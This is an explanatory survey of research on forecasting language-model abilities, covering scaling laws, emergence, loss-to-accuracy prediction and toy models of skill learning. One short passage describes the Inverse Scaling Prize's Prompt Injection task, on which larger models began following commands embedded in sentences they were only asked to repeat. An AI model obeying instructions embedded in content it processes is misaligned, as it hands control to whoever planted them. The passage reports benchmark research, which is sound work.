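As with exact match, a program passes only if many tokens are right, so their probabilities multiply. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used this to derive a formula like OpenAI's from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls toward zero as a power law in model size, with the same exponent for every token. The sum of these losses is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole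 answer, so that quantity follows a power law too. (A problem with several good solutions fits the derivation only roughly.)

In the made-up example below, minus the log pass rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.625 | 54% |

On an ordinary test, the two smallest models would both seem to score about zero. But someone who had measured their pass rates precisely could continue the halving and forecast a 29 percent pass rate for a model with a hundred times the compute of the second.

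Averaging also works better on the logarithms of the pass rates. If every problem has the same exponent but a different coefficient, the average of the logs is still an exact power law, but the average pass rate is not, because easy problems approach 100 percent while hard ones have barely improved. Sorting the problems into buckets similarly helps by separating problems that may improve at different speeds.

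But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves makes that model's average minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. The average log pass rate also doesn't determine the benchmark score. For example, an average equal to the logarithm of one half could come from a model that solves every problem half the time, which scores 50 percent, or from one that always solves half the problems and solves the rest a quarter of the time, which scores 62.5 percent.

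OpenAI extrapolated impressively far, but it was predicting the growth of an ability that its small models already had to some degree. An ability that the small models lacked would have shown up in the 15 problems OpenAI left out. OpenAI hypothesized that the power law holds for those problems too, but could not check this. Back-tests in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* also suggest that forecasts need some existing progress to work from.

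### Hindsight neglect and the Inverse Scaling Prize

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called hindsight neglect. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and fell again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100 percent.

The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organizers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that they received 99 submissions, tested them on models from several laboratories, and gave third prizes to 11. They gave no higher prizes, largely because the entries did not make a convincing enough case that the failures would matter in the real world.

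Each question in hindsight neglect describes a bet and its result, then asks whether the person made the right decision. In one, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The bet loses about $47 on average, so the right answer is no. Ten worked examples with correct answers precede the question, and in all of them good bets won and bad bets lost. A model could therefore get all ten right either by weighing the odds or by looking at whether the person won. Small models guess, but at around 10²² FLOPs, models from several developers dropped below chance, apparently because they had learned to go by the result.

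Extending that curve would have predicted further decline. Thinking about the two competing strategies would have given a somewhat better forecast. In November 2022, four months before OpenAI published its result, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim et al., 2022) reported tests of the prize tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Performance on six of the 11 tasks, including hindsight neglect, fell and then recovered as the models grew. The paper suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to wrong answers. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task despite the distractor.

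That account makes a reversal unsurprising, but it does not give the scale at which one should happen, and it is just as compatible with a model that never gets past the distractor. Wei, Kim and colleagues called it speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to be more specific by sorting the tasks into four causes of decline:

- an easier distractor task
- worked examples that are correct but misleading, as in hindsight neglect
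- memorized text that overrides the instructions
- imitation of human errors in the training data

They thought that recovery at larger scale was consistent with the explanations based on distractors and misleading examples, and that the outcome was harder to predict for memorized text or imitation. PaLM's results give little support to this distinction. On the six tasks involving distractors or misleading examples, performance fell and then recovered on three and improved throughout on one. It also fell and then recovered on three of the other five tasks.

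A trend can also reverse from improvement to decline. In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalize a sentence even when the sentence contains a command. Models got better at this until about 10²¹ FLOPs, then got worse as they became able to follow the command.

A forecaster could have learned more by testing the real task and the distractor separately. The PaLM experiments hint at this. On a logical deduction task, accuracy with the ordinary prompt fell and then recovered as model size increased, but even the smallest PaLM models were almost perfect after seeing one example with its reasoning written out. For hindsight neglect, a forecaster could have asked small models to judge bets without the misleading examples, then extrapolated their accuracy to larger models. This would have indicated when a model could weigh the odds, but perhaps not when it would do so despite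 the misleading examples.

### PassUntil and success rates near zero

To address the need for small models that sometimes succeed, Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, a method in which a model attempts each question until it has produced one or two correct answers. The estimated pass rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. They capped attempts at 10,000 per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks, so the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

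They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. In each series, they used the six smaller models, with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They either fitted one curve to the whole test or fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results. For questions too hard to give a usable curve, the per-question method also used the model's loss on the correct answer.

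| Test and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues report an error of 0.05 percent in their abstract, the smallest error among their four per-question forecasts. The other three were off by 2.9, 1.7 and 19 percent of the actual value. The extrapolation was short, because the target model used only about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Emoji Movie, which asks for a film title from a plot told in emojis, is a standard example of emergence, but the target model still solved it only about once in 400 attempts. PassUntil made the slope in the flat part of the curve measurable, which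 is a real advance, but nobody had yet used it to forecast the jump.

PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because random guesses succeed too often and hide small improvements. It also needs at least one success, and on three of eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask models to continue unusual patterns, the smallest one or two models had none in 100,000 attempts.

On the other five, pass rates were measurable but improved faster than the power law predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They proved that needing several reasoning steps cannot explain it. If each step follows its own power law, the hardest step eventually limits overall performance, so improvement slows relative to the law. They suggested instead that a network may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. If the best circuit determines success, improvement speeds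 up when a circuit that starts worse but improves faster becomes the best. A formula with two circuits fitted the data well, but it was fitted after the results were known, and Hu and colleagues called their test of the idea superficial. If they are right, a curve fitted to early progress may describe a circuit that no longer determines success in a larger model, and forecasting the change would require looking inside the network for the circuit that replaces it.

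### Forecasts published in 2025 and 2026

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, and hoped other developers would do the same. Marin, a team that develops language models openly, has done this for loss. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a registered forecast based on runs with 300 times less compute came within 0.2 percent of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model. The team also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. For a later model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time, it registered a loss of 2.252. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the actual loss was lower, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

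Accurate loss forecasts don't guarantee a useful product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks. They first rescaled multiple-choice scores so that chance counts as zero. They tested the fit on held-out models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to make it. The average error was 2 percentage points overall, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, but a forecast of emergence would have to start from such runs.

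OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of 1,000. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar formula on Pythia models and math problems, and found it reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target. OpenAI may have been able to extrapolate further because it had designed its training methods for predictability, whereas Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues had to use checkpoints from partway through existing training runs.

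In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues published *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the most direct attempt to forecast from scores near zero. They gave models graded amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models solve some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. They fitted one S-shaped surface to all these results and used it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no help.

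On Marin's models, accuracy on GSM8K stays near zero until about 10²² FLOPs. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 percent. For this forecast, the smaller models had help from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. An ordinary curve fitted to the unaided scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOPs. The forecast was tested on held-back data, since the large model already existed. The method also requires worked solutions or a stronger model to provide the help. The main comparison leaves out model families in which every model scores zero without help, so it does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

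## Predicting 46 benchmarks from pretraining loss

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's HumanEval pass rate directly from compute. Many later forecasters first predict a model's loss from its size and training data, then use that loss to predict its score on a particular test. Scaling laws predict loss well, but researchers disagree about how well loss predicts test scores.

### From loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three bodies of text: C4 and RefinedWeb, which are filtered web pages, and RedPajama, which also includes books, papers and program code. For the first step they rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of training compute and the number of training tokens per parameter. For the second they used a formula equivalent to

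$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where y is accuracy and x is validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to small models, with a positive and c negative. At high loss the exponential term nearly vanishes and accuracy sits at b, which should be close to chance. As loss falls, accuracy climbs faster and faster. If a is 1, b is 0 and c is minus the number of tokens in the answer, this becomes the exact-match formula p^L.

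Suppose a = 20, c = −2 and b = 0.25. Accuracy is then 26 percent at a loss of 4, 30 percent at 3, 38 percent at 2.5 and 62 percent at 2. Someone whose best model has a loss of 3 has to estimate the whole curve from a rise of five percentage points above chance.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small runs, and the score formula to those five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six runs together. When the training text was RedPajama, the predicted loss was within 0.7 percent of the real one, and the predicted error rate, averaged over 17 tasks, was within 0.05 percent of its true value. The 0.05 percent figure must owe something to luck, because the error-rate forecasts for the same size of model were off by 0.14 percent with C4 and 2.9 percent with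 RefinedWeb, and the forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama was off by 3.6 percent.

Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues, the predicted error rate was off by 26 percent for RedPajama and by about 80 percent for the other two corpora. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the predictions were off by 5 to 29 percent. An average is easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. Gadre and colleagues therefore forecast the average and left single tasks to future work. A developer can use the average to choose between training recipes, but not to tell whether a model will have a given ability.

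The choice of tasks also matters. Of the 46 tasks in the test collection, Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. It was reasonable to want to measure signal rather than noise, but this removed the tasks on which an ability might still emerge. Even on the 17 remaining tasks, the score formula needed results from a fairly large model. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

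### The other tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results for all 46 tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, followed the formula closely. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- inverse, where scores get worse as loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
- trendless
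- breakthrough, where an S-shaped curve fits better, as in emergence

The formula describes existing results on 39 percent of the tasks, but its success rate for forecasts could be lower. The figure also depends on which models were tested. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the trendless tasks may have been too hard for all of them. The tasks were sorted by the shape of their curves, with no stated numerical cutoff, so another reader might classify a few differently, but the formula would still fail on most of the benchmarks.

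### Changing the yardstick

To compare models trained on different corpora, a researcher has to measure their losses on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of text can reverse the result. They compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, using C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages as validation texts.

CoQA, one of the tasks, poses a series of conversational questions about a passage. At a given loss, models trained on RedPajama appeared better at it than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text, but worse when loss was measured on code. On HellaSwag, the two training corpora gave the same curve when loss was measured on C4 and clearly different curves when it was measured on code.

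Changing the validation text moves each point left or right on the plot but doesn't change the models' scores. The reversal probably occurs because C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a high loss on code for its level of English. That model therefore looks unusually good at English compared with a RedPajama model that has the same loss on code.

Experimental details also affect whether a trend appears. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, to plot them alongside the older models of Gadre and colleagues. The two projects shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the scores of Gadre and colleagues' models changed direction as loss fell, while DataDecide's followed a clean curve. The projects had used different architectures and prompts,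 and Gadre and colleagues gave fewer answer options per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend was visible across the wider range in the older project. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded one shared task, Social IQa, from their analysis because the testing software's answer key contained errors.

They trained no models and instead reused two existing projects. They note that this is enough to supply counterexamples, but that the projects might share undetected biases. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. Training neural networks was once notoriously unreliable and became routine as people understood it better. They think the same could happen with these forecasts.

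### When the training data stay the same

Much of this disorder goes away if the training data are fixed and the forecaster predicts task loss instead of accuracy. Task loss is the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, related it to loss on the training corpus by

$$L_{\text{task}} = K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

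where each E is the lowest loss that unlimited model size and data from that corpus could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curves came from 528 models trained on six corpora, and they generally held for models with 3.3 billion parameters and 20 times the compute.

In a harder test, Brandfonbrener and colleagues forecast the task loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model on a new corpus. They had eight small models trained on that corpus, plus a few small models and a large one trained on another. For each task, the better of their two methods missed by 1.2 percent on HellaSwag, 2.8 percent on the humanities questions in MMLU, 6.4 percent on its science and mathematics questions, and 10.2 percent on ARC-Easy. The better method varied by task, so a forecaster who had to choose in advance would have done somewhat worse.

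Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, then studied what moves a model off such a curve. They examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training setup at a time. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference. More surprisingly, neither did replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture without attention. The tokenizer mattered a little. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents shifted it slightly.

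Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens, all had an average validation loss of about 3.6, but their task losses on MMLU differed widely. The Mamba and transformer models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, had task losses of 2.14 and 2.24, while the pair trained on C4 had losses of 5.04 and 5.33.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues held back no checkpoints when fitting their curves, so they report no forecast errors. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, yet the models' task loss followed the curve as closely as it did on other tasks. Task loss can therefore be predictable while a model is still guessing, but it does not include the probabilities of the wrong options, so it does not determine when the model will start to beat chance.

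Lourie now relies on this correspondence himself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) treat models with the same training data and the same loss as having the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. This assumption is enough for a developer to choose between two architectures by picking the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, but it does not predict any particular ability. Lourie and colleagues checked the correspondence only on tasks such as ARC-Easy, on which very small models already show progress.

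### Model ladders

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted accuracy on individual tasks, which Gadre and colleagues had left open. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the performance of two larger models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models had the same architecture and training data mix as the larger ones, and training them took less than 1 percent of the two larger models' combined compute. They used the Chinchilla formula to predict task loss from model size and amount of training data, then an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from task loss.

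Across eight tasks, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the intermediate step and predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. Errors were largest on the two ARC tests. Forecasts tended to be worse on tasks where the largest ladder model's loss fluctuated between checkpoints, which a developer can measure before training the target.

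The forecast for MMLU was off by less than a point, which seems odd for a standard example of emergence. The question format explains this. Bhagia and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt, and counted the answer as correct if the right option scored highest. Small models beat chance in this format, but not in the usual one, where the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter.

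When Bhagia and colleagues tried the letter format, the ladder was useless for the second step. Both targets scored at chance at first, then each improved rapidly on every task at the same point, around training step 70,000 for the smaller and 20,000 for the larger. The shared timing suggests that the models were learning something common to all the tasks, perhaps how to match an option to its letter, rather than each task's subject matter. To forecast final MMLU accuracy in this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints of the targets themselves from after the jump, when the ability had already emerged. For the smaller target, this meant waiting until about half the training was done. The forecasts were then within half a point.

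### Proxy metrics

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to follow a solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this to replace general loss with metrics closer to the task. They ran each model over solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and recorded token-level statistics, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate metrics, then chose among them by how well each one extrapolated within the early part of training.

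The study used checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B up to step 80,000 to forecast the model's accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Its forecasts missed by an average of 2.4 percentage points over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on validation loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The table gives the eight benchmarks that this study shares with the ladder study. The two studies used different models and forecast over different distances, so the columns don't show which method is more accurate.

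| Error in percentage points | Bhagia and colleagues, 7B | Bhagia and colleagues, 13B | Patel and colleagues, proxy metric | Patel and colleagues, validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
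| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 13.1 |

Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 models from different families on six hard reasoning tests. A combination of proxy metrics, chosen using other tests, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' real scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The weaker correlation for loss is roughly what one would expect if loss tracks capability only among models with the same training data, since these models differed in both data and finetuning.

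The accuracy forecasts all come from one training run. On the hard reasoning tests, where early checkpoints are most likely to be at chance, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy metrics but not accuracy. The method may well give an early signal on such tests, but they have not shown that it can predict when accuracy will start to rise.

### The best scores at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high benchmark scores get for a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than loss. They used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, most of them finetuned, by many different people. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models should score below. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, the curve for a set of hard mathematics problems is at a 54 percent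 score.

They fitted the line to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. However, a line drawn far too high would also meet that standard, because 100 percent of models would fall below it. A second measure is more informative because it penalizes lines for being too high as well as too low. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped line's penalty was 21 percent lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

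Mathematics was the main exception. Newer models beat the old line more often than expected, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the period to 94 percent at the end. A curve based on compute could not have predicted this rise, because model size was fixed and the gain came from changes in how people trained the models. The mathematics result is also the closest the study comes to testing an ability that models initially lacked. Zhang and colleagues tested their lines only within the earlier models' range of compute, so they did not forecast what larger models would do.

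### What has to stay constant

A loss-based forecast holds only if the target model shares its pretraining data with the models used to fit the curve. The validation text and the test must also stay the same, including the test's prompt, the number of answer options and whether the model sees them. If the forecast is about a finished product, finetuning must stay comparable too. A developer can meet these conditions within one project, as Bhagia and colleagues did, but developers usually change several of these things at once between model generations.

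The small models also have to be as well tuned as the large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters after trying different numbers of combinations of settings, such as learning rates, at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64, one appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to tune, so trying too few combinations makes them look worse than they should and distorts the curve. Even after a thorough search, laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated, mainly because the runs provide little information about the lowest loss a model can reach.

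Finally, the relation between loss and score has to hold beyond the models already tested, and nobody can check this while every model still scores at chance. None of these studies predicted how accurate models would become on a task until some models had begun to score above chance. Finetuning the weaker models on the task is one way to get an earlier signal.

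## Skills in toy tasks whose arrival can be calculated

Forecasts based on pretraining loss are possible only once some model scores above chance. On a few artificial tasks, though, researchers can calculate when a skill will appear while the network still shows almost no sign of it. They can do this because they write the training data themselves, so they know every skill a network could learn from it and how often each skill is useful.

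### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity puzzle, the answer is the parity of a fixed few of the bits, and the network must learn from examples which ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues combined many such puzzles in one dataset in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Each input starts with a row of control bits, exactly one of which is on, to indicate which puzzle to solve.

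A small version might have three puzzles and six task bits, with puzzle 2 depending on bits 1, 3 and 6. The input 010 101101 has its second control bit on, so it selects puzzle 2. Task bits 1, 3 and 6 are all ones, and three is odd, so the answer is 1. Switching bit 6 to 0 would change the answer to 0, but switching bit 2 would not affect it.

Parity suits the study of emergence because using only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve a network's accuracy. If the answer depends on bits 1, 3 and 6, a network that ignores bit 6 can still only guess, since bit 6 is as likely to flip the answer as not. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, each puzzle depended on three of 100 bits, which allows 161,700 possible combinations.

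Some puzzles come up more often than others. The frequency of the kth most common puzzle is proportional to k^−(α+1), where the experimenter chooses a positive value for α. Michaud and colleagues used 500 puzzles and set α to 0.4, so the most common puzzle appeared 25 times as often as the tenth and 631 times as often as the hundredth. They trained small networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each puzzle the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, and the networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 puzzles, however, fell smoothly and followed a power law.

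### From separate skills to a smooth loss curve

Michaud and colleagues conjectured that language works the same way. In their quantization model, predicting text takes an enormous number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and how often each quantum is useful follows a power law, like the frequencies of the puzzles.

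A scaling law follows in a few lines. Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network that has the n most common quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where p_k is the frequency of the kth quantum and c is a constant. The sum runs over the quanta the network still lacks. Adding up k^−(α+1) for every k above n gives roughly n^−α/α, which is where the power law comes from. With α = 0.4, going from 100 quanta to 200 removes 24 percent of the avoidable loss. Each new quantum causes a small drop, and thousands of small drops look like a smooth curve.

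If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a power of model size with exponent α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network must train on a fixed number of examples, τ, that use a quantum before it learns that quantum. The rarest quantum it can learn from D examples is then the one for which D × pₙ = τ. A quantum half as common needs twice as much data, and the loss falls as a power of the amount of data with exponent α/(α+1).

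This would explain why loss is much easier to extrapolate than abilities. Researchers can calculate α from the slope of the loss curve, and from α how fast a growing network adds quanta, but not which quanta come next. Performance on a benchmark improves gradually if the quanta it requires are far apart in the frequency ranking, and jumps if it requires only one quantum or several that are close together. Forecasting a particular ability would require knowing how often it helps to predict the training text. Michaud and colleagues suggested estimating that frequency but did not try it on a language model.

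### A formula for each skill

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the abruptness from the training process. They began with a model simple enough to solve exactly:

$$f(i,x)=\sum_{k} a_k b_k\, g_k(i,x)$$

Here i is the puzzle and x is the task bits. The function gₖ gives the correct answer to puzzle k, written as +1 or −1, and 0 on every other puzzle. The model therefore has all the skills from the start, and training only has to raise the weight on each one. That weight is the product aₖbₖ, which Nam and colleagues call the skill's strength, Rₖ. The target output is the correct answer multiplied by a constant S, so a skill is complete when Rₖ = S.

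The loss on puzzle k is half the square of S − Rₖ, and only a fraction pₖ of the training examples belong to that puzzle. Training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, at a speed that depends on the learning rate η:

$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=\eta\,p_k\,b_k\,(S-R_k),\qquad \frac{db_k}{dt}=\eta\,p_k\,a_k\,(S-R_k)$$

If aₖ and bₖ start out equal, the two equations combine into one for the strength:

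$$\frac{dR_k}{dt}=2\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(S-R_k)$$

Growth is slow at first because Rₖ is small, and slow at the end because little remains to be gained. In between it is fast. (The simplest models of epidemics use the same equation.) The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S t}}$$

The initial delay comes from multiplying two parameters. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this with a model that has one parameter per skill. In that model, the speed of learning depends only on the distance left to go, so learning is fastest at the start and there is no plateau. With two parameters, the speed of each is proportional to the size of the other, so both grow slowly while they are small and faster as they get larger. The layers of a neural network multiply in a similar way, which is the reason to expect networks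 to behave like the two-parameter model.

A real network does not start with gₖ and must learn which three bits matter. Nam and colleagues represented this extra work by one constant, B², which multiplies the exponent in the formula and so slows every skill by the same factor. They trained a two-layer network on a single puzzle and found that B² = 1/22 fitted its progress, meaning that it learned about 22 times more slowly than the simple model. They then used the same constant for networks learning five puzzles.

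Setting the strength to half of S gives the time at which a skill is half learned:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln\!\left(S/R_k(0)-1\right)}{2\eta B^2 S\,p_k}$$

If all the skills start equally weak, pₖ is the only quantity here that differs between them. The time is therefore proportional to 1/pₖ, and so to k^(α+1). The table shows this for five skills with α = 0.6. The values in the last column are for skills that each start at a thousandth of their full strength.

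| Skill | Share of training examples | Time to half strength (first skill = 1) | Strength when the first skill is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 0.2% |

When the first skill is half learned, the other four have barely improved, but the formula already predicts when each will be learned.

### Tests on real networks

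Nam and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with two-layer networks of 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on five parity tasks that each depended on three of 32 bits. Over at least ten runs, the skills began to rise at about the predicted times but took longer than predicted to reach full strength. This delay occurs because several neurons compute each parity together, and some learn more slowly than others.

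A transformer behaved similarly. With α = 0.9, the time the kth skill took to reach 5 percent of its full strength was proportional to k^1.9 over five runs, as the formula implies. The fifth skill therefore took about 21 times as long as the first to reach that level.

Nam and colleagues also built versions of the model for data and for network width, each again using one constant from a network trained on a single puzzle. For data, the constant was 800 examples of a puzzle. At the frequencies in the table, the first skill would need a training set of about 1,350 examples and the fifth about 17,700. The real networks went from failure to success more abruptly than this version predicts. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a handful of examples from a rare puzzle as noise among the common ones. For width, the constant was four hidden neurons per skill, so five skills need twenty.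 Results varied much more between runs in this case, because some networks used their few neurons on a rare skill before learning a common one.

A curve fitted to the fifth skill's early scores could hardly have predicted its arrival as well, because those scores barely change. But most of the success comes from the simple rule that a skill's waiting time is inversely proportional to its frequency. The threshold that Michaud and colleagues assumed gives the same ratios between waiting times without differential equations. Nam and colleagues added a reason for the rule and the shape of each skill's rise.

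The puzzles were also a favorable case because they were equally hard, each depending on three bits, and their frequencies were far apart. A network therefore mostly finished learning one skill before it began the next, so the skills hardly interfered with each other. *Position* gives this separation as the reason a model with ready-made skills can stand in for a network that has to discover them.

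### A small language with a threshold

Many abilities in language rest on a shared foundation, unlike parity puzzles, which have nothing in common with each other. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied such abilities using an invented language. Its grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and its type constraints fix which words can go with which things. For example, a man can be tall and can walk to a building. A telephone cannot walk, so a sentence about a walking telephone breaks a type constraint even if its grammar is correct.

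The language has 900 entities, such as "man" and "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall" and "walk", divided evenly among ten classes. Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer to write sentences freely, to unscramble shuffled sentences, and to write sentences containing given words. They generated new sentences for every training step, so memorizing whole sentences would not have helped it much.

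They call a capability emergent only if it meets three conditions:

- performance on a task that needs the capability improves sharply
- several tasks improve sharply at the same time
- the sharp improvement coincides with the network's learning of a structure in the data that the capability depends on

This definition is stricter than one based on the shape of a single curve. A parity skill would fail the second condition, because a network learns each puzzle separately. The stricter definition is useful for forecasting because, if several abilities jump together, a forecaster can look for what they have in common, write a test for that shared structure, and use the test to tell when another training run is about to improve.

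In the experiment, the transformer learned the structures first, starting with the grammar, which took about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects. Shortly afterward, it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at writing with given words, but only on sentences that did not depend on which descriptions fit which entities. The loss on these tasks dropped too, so the jumps did not result from how the researchers scored the tasks.

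A third change began at around 10,000 steps, when the network's accuracy at matching descriptions to entities started to rise from about 15 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. Memorizing every pairing in the training data so far would have given an accuracy of at most 20 percent, so the network must have been inferring pairings that were not in that data.

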